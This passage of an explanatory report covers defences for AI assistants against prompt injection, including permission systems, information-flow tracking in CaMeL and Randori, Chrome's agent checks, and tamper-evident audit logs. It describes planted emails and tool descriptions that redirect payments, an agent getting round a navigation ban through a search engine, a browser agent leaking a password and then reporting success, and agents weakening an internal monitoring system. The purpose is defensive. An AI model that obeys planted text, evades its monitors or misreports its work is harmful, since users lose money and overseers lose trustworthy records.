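Mara named her supplier but not its account number, so the second rule may start without a payee. In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is ordinary software, then compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P*′. Progent accepts the change automatically if the new rules allow only calls that the old rules allowed, that is, if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Any other change needs approval.

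This prevents a planted email from quietly adding a permission, but it doesn't rule out a payment to the false payee. Suppose the first rule allows a payment of up to €84.20 to anyone, and the false notice leads the model to write a new rule that names the stranger's account. The new rule allows fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would apply it without asking Mara. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their rules also can't govern clicks on a screen, because a click has no named payee or amount.

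The Progent paper reports tests on AgentDojo, a widely used 2024 benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated bank accounts, mailboxes, travel services and Slack workspaces, and plants attackers' text in the data they read. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every update that widened the rules was approved automatically. The initial rules alone, before any updates, reduced it to 2.5%, and human review of the rules reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the updates widened the rules, so users would get few approval requests.

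Shi and colleagues found little loss of useful work, but Ma and colleagues measured a larger loss on AgentDojo, of 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points across five models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without Progent and 6.7% with it. Rules derived from a request probably work much better when the request already makes clear which tools the agent will need.

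### Checking the browser's requests

If Mara's bank offers only a website, the assistant has to use it by clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule that allows a click at position (246, 1023) is useless, because the button there changes with the page and screen size. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) also tried forbidding an agent to navigate directly to a site, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

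ceLLMate, their browser extension, checks the web requests that clicks produce. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", a file that connects each type of request to an action such as "place order". The site, or another trusted party, also supplies a menu of rules for those actions. A language model picks the rules a task needs from the user's request alone, and the user confirms them before the agent starts. Mara's bank could offer the rule "one payment of at most this amount to this payee". The limit on the number matters, since an agent restricted to orders under $50 could otherwise place two for $49.

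Some facts needed to check permissions are missing from the request. Amazon's order request, for instance, omits the total, so ceLLMate reads it from the checkout page beforehand and has to make sure the figure is still current.

To test enforcement in the worst case, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, including by deleting a project and stealing an access token. The active rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. Each script attempted something the rules plainly forbade, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker misuses a permitted action. For example, ceLLMate would let an agent post a stolen secret in an issue, because it doesn't check the content of comments. ceLLMate also made pages load 7.25% to 15% slower, depending on the size of the sitemap.

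Errors in choosing the rules would cause some ordinary tasks to fail under ceLLMate, but the study did not count how many fail in total. Models chose the right set of rules for 94% to 100% of tasks. In one mistake, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, and the model chose the permission for the shopping cart. When retail tasks also needed a value such as a spending limit, the models got both the rules and the value right 81% to 97% of the time.

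ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates and that often carry data in a site's private format. If a sitemap leaves out an action, the agent is no better contained than it is today. An extension can't check a payment that another program makes outside the browser.

### Confining the process

The assistant might pay through an MCP server that runs as a program on Mara's laptop. By default, such a program can usually read her files and contact any address on the internet. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server inside a container, an isolated environment where the operating system allows access only to selected files and network addresses. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, and the user approves the details. A payment server might get access to the bank's address and one stored credential,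 but none of Mara's documents.

AgentBound stopped all nine test attacks that tried to go beyond the permitted resources. In one, a Google Maps server secretly replaced Google's address with the attacker's. But AgentBound could not stop a time server whose description contained a planted instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers to another account, because the transfer still went through a permitted service. Mara's false payee would get past AgentBound in the same way, since the container only restricts the connection to the bank, and the real and false payments both use that connection.

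The container added 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation on a Mac and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started. Bühler and colleagues did not measure failed tasks either, but a manifest that omits access the server needs would make tasks fail. They had a model write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 to the developers. Of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as it was. Compared with handwritten manifests for 48 servers, the model's manifests left out 23 kinds of access and added 6 that the servers didn't need.

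### Checking at the bank

Every payment from Mara's account passes through the bank's server, whether it starts in her browser, in an MCP server or on a thief's computer. The bank's server is therefore the only one of these places where complete mediation of her payments is possible. The bank also has records of her balance, her limits and the accounts she has paid before, but not of her request or the text that the assistant has read.

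Whatever Mara decided has to reach the bank in a form that its software can check. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's system turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service, which checks the credential correctly, would also deliver the summary to Bob. They state the requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ gives the effects they allow. The function α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ contains everything the policy permits. If Mara approves a payment of €84.20 to her supplier and the assistant receives a token for "payments", the left side includes a payment to a stranger, which the policy does not permit, so the requirement fails even though the token is genuine.

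The time of the check matters too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, although nobody has changed the policy. A check made when the order entered the queue is out of date by the time the order runs. Shajari's design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number and, just before an order takes effect, rejects it if its number is old. The design has been tested only with a simulated broker. Similarly, if Mara withdraws her permission the night before a payment is due, the bank should check again when it moves the money.

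No published figure shows how well a real bank's checks protect against misled agents. The closest evidence is the PAuth experiment described earlier, in which the services' checks stopped every altered call but sometimes required asking the user a question.

### How Chrome combines its checks

A product can check permissions in more than one of these places. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several checks that Google applies to the Gemini agent in its browser. Gemini's planning model reads web pages and proposes the next action. Google trains it to resist known attacks but assumes that text planted in a page can still mislead it, so other components limit what it can do.

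The first limit is on which origins the agent can access. An origin is roughly a site's address, such as https://bank.example, and browsers already keep pages from different origins apart. For each task, the design keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. When the planner proposes an origin, a gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. If a page includes an advertisement from an unlisted origin, Chrome does not show the advertisement to the model.

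Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only read-writable origins, with no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. Parker said Google wanted to learn how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

For Mara's errand, the lists would contain her supplier, her bank and probably her mail, so the agent could not access her health insurer. But they would not block the false notice, which arrives in her mail, or the payment, which leaves through her bank, because the task needs access to both. The lists are also coarse, as Meng and colleagues observe. Once the agent has read and write access to the bank, it can change a postal address as well as pay a bill.

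Chrome also has to check the addresses that the agent opens, because a misled agent could leak Mara's bank balance by opening one such as https://thief.example/?balance=3120. A model checks whether a new origin is relevant before the planner opens it or a page sends the agent there. If the planner wrote the address itself, ordinary code also checks that the address is known and public, which one containing Mara's balance should fail.

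A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every action the planner proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered content of web pages, so instructions in a page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and gives the planner feedback. After repeated vetoes, the planner can hand control back to the user. The critic could reasonably veto an attempt to change Mara's password, but a payment of €84.20 to the wrong account would be much harder to catch because the critic, like Claude Code's classifier, doesn't see the bill.

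The remaining protection is Mara's own confirmation. Chrome checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a password from Google Password Manager, which the model can't read. Before a payment or a message, the agent "will try to" pause for permission or ask the user to take the last step. The wording is weaker here because recognising a button that makes a payment or sends a message partly depends on a model, whereas code can look up a bank's address in a list. Mara would therefore have to confirm the visit to her bank, and would probably get a chance to notice the stranger's account number before the money left.

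Chrome also scans each page for planted instructions while the planner is working. Parker gives no success rates for any of these layers. The main outside evidence is Zenity's 2026 work on browser agents, described earlier, which found problems in Google's agent too.

### Tracking where a value came from

A payment to a false payee is hard to stop because a stranger's account number looks just like the supplier's. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and keeps that label attached as programs copy and combine the data.

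Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two basic labels, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from *x* and *y* gets the labels of both:

label(*x* combined with *y*) = label(*x*) ∪ label(*y*).

Data can carry labels, such as S for secret and U for untrusted. A user's bank balance is labelled {S}, a sentence from a stranger's email is labelled {U}, and a message that contains both is labelled {U, S}. A payment tool can then reject any payee labelled U, and a mail tool can block anything labelled S from being sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

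CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this method to agents. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. The planning model receives Mara's request but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the supplier's site is down and the bill has to come from her mail, the program might be:

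```
mails   = search_mail("electricity bill")
bill    = extract(mails, "account number and amount due")
receipt = pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
send_mail(to=accountant, attachment=receipt)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the second line, it calls the reading model, which has no tools and can only return values. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.

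The false notice reaches only the reading model, so it can't add a step to the program that would make the assistant forward Mara's mail or reset her password. It can still get the reading model to return the stranger's account number. If the payment rule accepts a payee only from Mara or from the bank's list of accounts she has paid before, the interpreter stops the payment because this number came from an email. If the payment had gone ahead, the interpreter would also have checked that the accountant was allowed to read the receipt before the program's last line sent it.

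The rule would also block the real account number if it came from the genuine bill in the same inbox. A better program would take the account number from the bank's list and only the amount from the email. The false notice could then change the amount but not the recipient, and a €100 limit would contain the loss.

### What the separation costs

Ma and colleagues tested Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last three show the percentage of adapted attacks that succeeded.

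| Model | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: Progent | Tasks: CaMeL | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Progent | Attacks: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 78.9 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

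No attack on a banking task succeeded against CaMeL with any of the five models. But the drop in completed tasks is hard to justify for a model that already resists most attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate by 1.3 points and the share of completed tasks by 29.8 points. Progent reduced the attack success rate by the same amount, while the share of completed tasks fell by 7 points.

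Garby and colleagues measured the effect of CaMeL's label checks by running it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the checks on and off. Turning the checks on reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Even with the checks off, attacks succeeded in only 1 of 240 attacked runs with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan, so planning before reading was enough to stop the attack. However, these were the benchmark's standard attacks. An attacker who knew about the design would target a value the plan uses, such as an account number, and the label checks matter most against that kind of attack.

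CaMeL also takes more work to set up, because the planner has to write code for a tool's output before any output exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that it needed a description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. Its developers consider this a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools, but ordinary web pages rarely come with such a description. Meng and colleagues mention a version for agents that operate a screen, but an attacker can still alter the page to steer the plan into a valid but unintended branch. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), partly because it writes longer programs.

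Tracking every flow is difficult even in a small program. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL that works like this:

```
rich = True
low  = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_mail(to=stranger, text="rich")
```

CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it. If Mara has more than €10,000, the third line makes "low" false and marks it as secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so "rich" stays true and never gets a label. The email goes out and reveals something about her balance. A planner that has read only Mara's request has no reason to write such a program, but the example shows that labels alone don't guarantee secrecy. Garby and colleagues built a language for agents and gave computer-checked proofs that it prevents leaks of this kind.

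### When the instructions are in the data

The main objection to strict separation is that people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests give every detail, such as a change to a given address. "Pay the bill in this file" states the action, but the payee and amount have to come from the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the actions open, so a planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't write a useful program.

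Relaxing the separation for such tasks is risky because they are also the easiest to attack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when it left details open and 87.5% when it left the action open. In CaMeL, for example, Garby and colleagues saw that when the planner was asked to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file contained. With the label checks off, the program also carried out the attacker's instructions.

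Their own agent, Randori, uses a narrower exception called endorsement. The planner may declare that an untrusted value can serve a particular purpose, for instance that the payee may come from a certain file, but only before the agent reads any real data. Randori also tests its program on simulated tools first, so that a failed attempt doesn't make a real payment that the next attempt repeats. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Without endorsements, completion rates fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points for the two models tested that way.

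Both successful attacks were close to Mara's case. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of information-flow control in general, since labels record where a payment request came from but not whether it is genuine. The AgentDojo version is somewhat artificial because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, the planted text in one such task overwrites the bill, so even a perfect agent could not find out what to pay. Mara's inbox contains both the real bill and the false notice, so a careful agent could at least compare them.

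Later designs try to reduce the number of tasks that strict rules block. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if its policy can trace the value to the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 66.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with CaMeL's 52.6%, and adapted attacks succeeded equally rarely against both. According to Zhou and Zhang, SPIDES carries labels from the parts of a web page to the agent's clicks and typing, which could bring this protection to sites without a programming interface. Prudentia separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval of an action. With Prudentia, Mara's assistant could ask whether to accept a new account number from an unfamiliar sender before asking her to approve a payment of €84.20.

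## What the audit log must record, and how it can be trusted

Suppose €84.20 leaves Mara's account, and a month later the supplier sends her a reminder because it never received the money. Someone at the bank, or at the company that makes her assistant, now has to find out what happened. The assistant will have left several kinds of record, but most of them serve other purposes:

| Record | Main reader | Contents | Weakness as evidence |
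|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The user | Her messages and the assistant's replies | Includes the model's own account of what it did |
| Work log on the screen | The user | Short descriptions of steps, such as "Opened the bank's website" | Leaves out details to stay readable |
| Debugging trace | The developer | Timings, errors, calls to models and tools | May cover only some tasks and omit their contents |
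| Audit log | An investigator | Who did what, under which authority and with what result | Depends on its fields and on who could alter it |

A transcript can be badly wrong. In the attack on the Comet browser described earlier, the agent sent a stored password to the researchers and then reported that it had finished the task, so a transcript of that session would have looked like a success.

The problem with debugging traces is that they may be incomplete. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for such traces, allows for "sampling decisions", by which developers keep some traces and drop others. Sampling is sensible for finding out why a tool is slow, but the dropped traces may include the record of the payment that Mara disputes.

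### Telling three payments apart

A good test of an audit log is whether an investigator could use it, without asking anyone, to tell which of these happened:

- Mara made the payment herself.
- The assistant made it because she asked.
- The assistant made it after reading a planted message, and used the account number in that message.

If the assistant worked in Mara's browser, the bank's own entry looks the same in the first two cases. In the third, the payee is different, but Mara could have chosen that payee too.

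The log must record the user whose authority the request used and the agent that made the request, so that Mara's payment can be distinguished from the assistant's. The agent's entry should include its version, so that a maker that discovers a faulty version can find everything else that version did. It should also name the model, because the maker can replace the model without changing the app. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that answered. The log must also include a credential reference, which identifies the cookie or token without containing it, so that the right one can be cancelled if a thief has copied it.

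The log must record more to distinguish an ordinary payment from one caused by a planted message. It must include the task Mara requested, with an identifier shared by all the resulting actions. It must record each action with all its arguments, because "create payment" alone could mean a payment to the supplier or to a stranger. It must also record the source of the content the agent read. A system like CaMeL already tracks where each value came from and can copy this into the log. The software around an ordinary agent can only list what the model had received before it initiated the payment.

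The remaining fields show whether the controls worked. The log should record the permission in force at the time, the decision to allow or refuse the request, and the version of the rule behind that decision. Suppose Mara's limit was €100 on 4 December and she lowered it to €50 a week later. An investigator who compared the payment with the current limit would wrongly conclude that it broke the rule. The approval entry should preserve what the screen showed her, because "approved" alone doesn't show whether she saw the account number. The result should be the bank's answer, or "unknown" if the connection dropped before an answer came, because the assistant may pay again if the software records "failed" instead.

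The log should also record refused requests. If the bank blocks an attempt to pay a stranger at 14:03, the record of that attempt may be the only warning before a better one at 15:00.

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by a similar list: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session and the evidence of where content came from. They distinguish the path of authority from the path of content. Mara's mailbox lies on both, since the assistant needs authority to read it and strangers can write to it. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it. Few of the documented deployments they found reliably allow all three.

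### One full record

With these fields, the record of Mara's payment might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "evt-318",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:03:22Z",
  "request_id": "req-6f1c",
  "user": "mara",
  "agent": { "name": "assistant.example", "version": "4.2",
             "model": "model-2026-11" },
  "task": { "id": "task-77",
            "request": "Pay the electricity bill and send the
                        receipt to my accountant" },
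  "credential_ref": "token 5120",
  "permission": "one payment, at most EUR 100, any payee,
                 until 14:10 on 4 December 2026",
  "action": "create_payment",
  "arguments": { "payee_account": "(the supplier's account)",
                 "amount": "84.20", "currency": "EUR" },
  "decision": { "outcome": "allowed", "rule": "payment-limit",
                "rule_version": 12 },
  "approval": { "time": "2026-12-04T14:02:58Z",
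                "method": "fingerprint",
                "screen": "Pay EUR 84.20 to (the supplier's account)" },
  "sources": { "payee_account": "bank's list of past payees",
               "amount": "November bill, supplier's website" },
  "result": { "status": "paid", "bank_reference": "PAY-90217" }
}
```

If the assistant had followed the false notice, the log would show the stranger's account number as the payee and on the approval screen, with a source something like "email 5512, unknown sender". Everything else could be the same, including Mara's fingerprint if she didn't notice the number. Without the sources, an investigator would find a permitted payment that Mara had approved, and might reasonably conclude that she had picked the payee herself.

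If Mara had paid by hand, the assistant's log would contain no record of the payment. But unless the log is complete, a missing record is not good evidence that the assistant didn't pay.

### Joining the agent's log to the bank's

The assistant's software can record Mara's request, the email and the approval. Its only evidence that money moved is the bank's reply, and it has no record of payments Mara makes without the assistant. The bank reliably records every payment from her account, but not what she asked for or what the assistant had read. A delegation token would let the bank log the assistant's name too, but the log still wouldn't include the email.

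A shared identifier connects the assistant's log to the bank's. Before the assistant pays, its software creates a random value, "req-6f1c", and writes it to the assistant's log. It then sends the value to the bank with the payment. The bank logs the value beside its own reference, PAY-90217, and returns that reference to the assistant's software, which logs it too. An investigator can then look up either value in either log.

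This settles the earlier case in which the supplier received €84.20 twice. If one of the bank's two entries has an identifier from the assistant's log and the other has none, the assistant probably paid once and Mara paid once by hand. If each has a different identifier from that log, the assistant paid twice. If an identifier appears only in the assistant's log, the request never reached the bank or the bank did not carry it out.

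A bank website that accepts only cookies and form fields usually has no place for such a value. Investigators then have to match entries by time, amount and payee, which is least reliable when two identical payments occur within a minute.

OpenAI's safety alerts to developers who build on its models include request and response identifiers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to use these identifiers to find the affected work in their own records. The alert contains little evidence. Its reason only describes a category of concern, and can be empty, for example when the customer has chosen not to let OpenAI retain data. An alert may also report that OpenAI paused the request, but this doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that earlier actions were reversed, so developers have to check their own task and tool records.

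Each record also needs its own identifier. OpenAI delivers the log entries for its workspace agents "at least once", so the same entry can arrive twice, and one payment of €84.20 could look like two. Customers use the event identifier to remove the duplicates.

### What products and standards record now

OpenAI sells organisations a fairly detailed log. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced the Compliance Logs Platform in December 2025, which exports files that nobody can change once written. It covers more than the compliance logs for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which left out the agent's individual actions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) documents separate entries for the request and the response when ChatGPT uses a connected app, such as a mail or document service.

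In OpenAI's sample log, ChatGPT queries Google Drive for recent architecture decisions, and half a second later the app returns the titles and addresses of two documents. The entry gives the user's identifier and email address as the "actor", although ChatGPT made the call. The "principal" is the customer's workspace. None of the documented fields links a response to its request, so an investigator who found two similar calls in one conversation would have to match each response to its request by time and content.

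OpenTelemetry is an attempt to standardise such records across products. Its conventions describe a "span", the record of one timed operation, for each tool call and each run of an agent. The table compares both formats with the fields that the test requires:

| Field | OpenAI's app log | OpenTelemetry's agent and tool spans |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, as the actor | None |
| Agent and version | Name of the connected app, but no agent version | Yes, where the application supplies them |
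| Task | Conversation identifier, sometimes empty | Conversation identifier, when available |
| Credential reference | None | None |
| Permission in force | None | None |
| Action and arguments | Yes | Tool name; arguments only if the developer opts in |
| Decision and rule version | None | None |
| Approval | None | None |
| Source of content read | Earlier app responses in the same conversation | Identifier of the data source, where one applies |
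| Result | Yes, in a standardised form | Type of error; full result only if the developer opts in |

OpenAI's app log does fairly well on the test. An investigator could distinguish Mara's own payment from one made through ChatGPT, because only the ChatGPT payment would produce an entry. If a mail app had returned the false notice earlier in the conversation, the investigator could look for the stranger's account number in the log. But the sample response contains only titles and links, so the text of a planted message might not be recorded. The conversation identifier can also be empty for calls that run in the background, when the user is least likely to be watching. Nor could the investigator tell from the log what Mara approved or what limit applied.

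OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes broader logs for agents that colleagues share. The logs cover each run, each call to a connected app, the login used for that call, and each time the agent reads or writes its memory. Memory matters because a planted message can stay there for weeks before it affects a payment. Customers can also export each agent's configuration and a record of every change to it, so an investigator could work out which version was active. The listed events don't include approvals, even though actions that change something require a person's approval by default.

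According to the same overview, Slack, the workplace chat service, can't pause an agent's run so that each person who calls on the agent can log in. The agent therefore generally uses its own connection or one its builder set up. The service it connects to may then record the builder's name for something a colleague requested, and only the two logs together would show who had asked.

OpenTelemetry has these gaps because it was designed for developers. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* notes that the format identifies the software that ran, which a developer needs, but not who authorised it or under what constraints, which an auditor needs. TinyFish is a vendor, but the published fields support its claim. Developers can add their own fields, though two companies that do so separately will probably choose different ones. The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's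 notice *Moved* links to a new repository for the current version, so later releases may fill some of the gaps.

OpenAI offers its compliance logs to Enterprise and Edu customers. Mara has a personal account, so she would have to start from her chat history and bank statement.

### Storage the agent cannot alter

Even a complete record is poor evidence if the agent could have changed it. The false notice that redirects Mara's payment could also contain instructions for the assistant to delete the email and alter the log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

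The model should therefore not write the log. The enforcement point that checks each payment can write it instead, because it already handles the arguments and the decision. It should send each entry to a separate system, under a different account, that accepts new entries but offers no way to change or delete old ones. An agent that took over Mara's laptop could then send false entries, but the earlier ones would remain.

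This protects the log from the agent but not from whoever runs the storage. If the assistant's maker runs it and Mara accuses the maker of losing her money, she has only the maker's word that nobody edited the log, unless the log uses a hash chain, which lets other people check for edits.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash code also covers the code before it, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. Here are three of Mara's entries, shortened, with H as the hash function and ‖ joining two pieces of text:

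```
h1 = H(start ‖ "14:02:58 Mara approves EUR 84.20 to supplier")
h2 = H(h1 ‖ "14:03:22 assistant pays EUR 84.20 to supplier")
h3 = H(h2 ‖ "14:04:10 assistant emails receipt to accountant")
```

Suppose the maker sends h3 to the bank at 14:05, and someone later changes the amount in the second entry to €48.20. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a different code for that entry and therefore a different final code, which does not match the bank's copy. Deleting the second entry or swapping two entries also changes the final code.

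The bank's copy is essential because someone who controls the storage can edit the second entry and recalculate h2 and h3, producing a forged chain that is still consistent. They could also remove the last entry, leaving a valid chain that ends at h2. An outsider who holds the original h3 can detect both changes. Entries can be rewritten undetected until a code that covers them is held outside the maker's control, so sending out the latest code once a day leaves new entries exposed for up to a day.

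### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward when only one entry is in dispute. To prove to the supplier that entry 318 belongs to a log of a million entries, the maker would have to hand over the 999,682 entries that follow it, including other customers' payments.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries it looks like this:

```
a  = H(entry 1)     b  = H(entry 2)
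c  = H(entry 3)     d  = H(entry 4)
ab = H(a ‖ b)       cd = H(c ‖ d)
root = H(ab ‖ cd)
```

The maker sends only the root to outsiders. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the supplier that entry along with *a* and *cd*. The supplier calculates *b* from the entry, *ab* from *a* and *b*, and then the root from *ab* and *cd*. If the result matches the root the maker sent earlier, the entry was in the log at that time.

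In a log of four entries, a proof contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of *n* entries therefore contains about log₂ *n* hashes. Twenty are enough for a million entries, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With the common SHA-256 function, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes 640 bytes. The supplier sees Mara's entry and the 20 hashes, but nobody else's payments.

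The maker could still keep two trees and give one root to the bank and another to Mara. The bank and Mara would discover this only by comparing roots, which is a reason to publish them. Public logs of website certificates already use Merkle trees in this way.

### What an intact log cannot show

Neither structure can prove that an event reached the log. For about three months, OpenAI's API platform, which developers use to reach its models, silently dropped audit records of events such as creating an API key, adding a user or deleting a project. In November 2025, OpenAI had split a large service into smaller ones, and one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish log entries. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI was not monitoring for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from a customer on 19 February 2026 and deployed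 a fix a little over two hours after opening an incident.

It could reconstruct some of the entries from other data, but not who had made each change, because the "actor" details, including the user, the key or session and the network address, existed nowhere else. For six of the eighteen affected event types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. A hash chain over this log would have passed every check, because the missing entries had never been part of it.

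OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding the actor's details to its existing database objects, as a second source for recovering lost entries. For payments, the enforcement point can be stricter, writing the log entry first and sending the payment only after the storage confirms that it has the entry. If the log fails, payments stop. Mara would probably accept this for a bill, but not if the same rule blocked every page the assistant opens. Comparing the assistant's log with the bank's each night would also reveal missing entries, if payments carry a shared identifier.

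A hash chain preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. If the assistant's software records €84.20 but sends €8,420, the false figure stays unchanged in the log, and only the bank's record contradicts it.

The log also can't establish why a model acted. It can show that the assistant read the false notice at 14:01 and paid the account named in it at 14:03. But the notice contains both a false account number and an instruction addressed to automated assistants, so the model may have followed the instruction, or it may have mistaken the notice for a genuine bill, as a person might. The model's own explanation would be more generated text, and might be wrong.

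Investigators can better judge whether the instruction caused the payment by running the task again. They could give the same model the same inputs a hundred times, then remove the instruction, keep the account number and run it another hundred times. If the model paid the stranger far more often with the instruction present, the instruction probably caused the original payment. This test requires the complete inputs, the settings and a model version that the maker may have retired by then. OpenTelemetry has a field for the "seed", a number that steers a model's random choices, but according to its description, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely.

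### What a full log costs

The fields that make a log useful also make it dangerous to keep, because they can contain private data. The simplest way to record what the assistant read is to save every email and a screenshot of every page. A screenshot of the bank's site would include Mara's balance and recent transactions, though the assistant needed neither to make the payment. The copy can also last longer than the original. OpenAI fetches data from connected apps when ChatGPT needs them and doesn't keep them in a long-term index, but its log entries preserve the requests and responses "even when the underlying data existed only transiently".

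Arguments can contain secrets too. If the assistant opens a password-reset link, the address in its tool call works as a temporary password, and a log that records all arguments would expose it to everyone with access to the log. OpenAI keeps the tokens for connected apps out of the model's input, which should also keep them out of the arguments the model writes, but this doesn't protect a password that a user pastes into the chat. The enforcement point should replace known secrets with references before it writes an entry, although it can't recognise every secret in free text.

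By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs, and it marks tool arguments and results as possibly sensitive. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing this content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace.

The same approach lets a company delete content without breaking a hash chain. The chain covers a hash of the email instead of the email itself. When the company deletes the email, the hash remains, the chain still passes its checks, and Mara can later prove that a copy from her own mailbox is the text the assistant read. For short values, the software should add a random number before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash all 500,000 amounts from €0.01 to €5,000 and find the one that matches.

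At work, an agent's audit log also records what its users do. OpenAI's exports can include staff members' messages to ChatGPT, their email addresses and the time of each request. Elastic, whose software imports these logs, lists conversation messages alongside role changes and app connections. A security team needs these records to investigate a leak, but a manager could use them to see who started late or asked for help with easy tasks. Separate access controls would help prevent this, as would a rule that nobody opens message content except to investigate a specific incident.

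Deciding how long to keep logs involves a similar conflict. OpenAI keeps its exported log files for 30 days and can't recreate them later for a customer that wasn't collecting them. The supplier's reminder reached Mara after a month, when such files would already be being deleted. OpenAI's own logging fault wasn't discovered for about three months. But it is hard to justify keeping six months of Mara's email in a log in case of a dispute over €84.20. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record of each payment for as long as someone could dispute it, and delete the emails and screenshots after a few weeks unless somebody has raised a problem.

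### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties in three articles, which apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are broadly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

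Article 12 mostly lets providers choose which fields to log. Its only detailed list is for certain biometric systems, whose logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require a record of the user's approval, the permission in force or the source of what an agent read. A log could therefore satisfy the article and still fail the test of the three payments.

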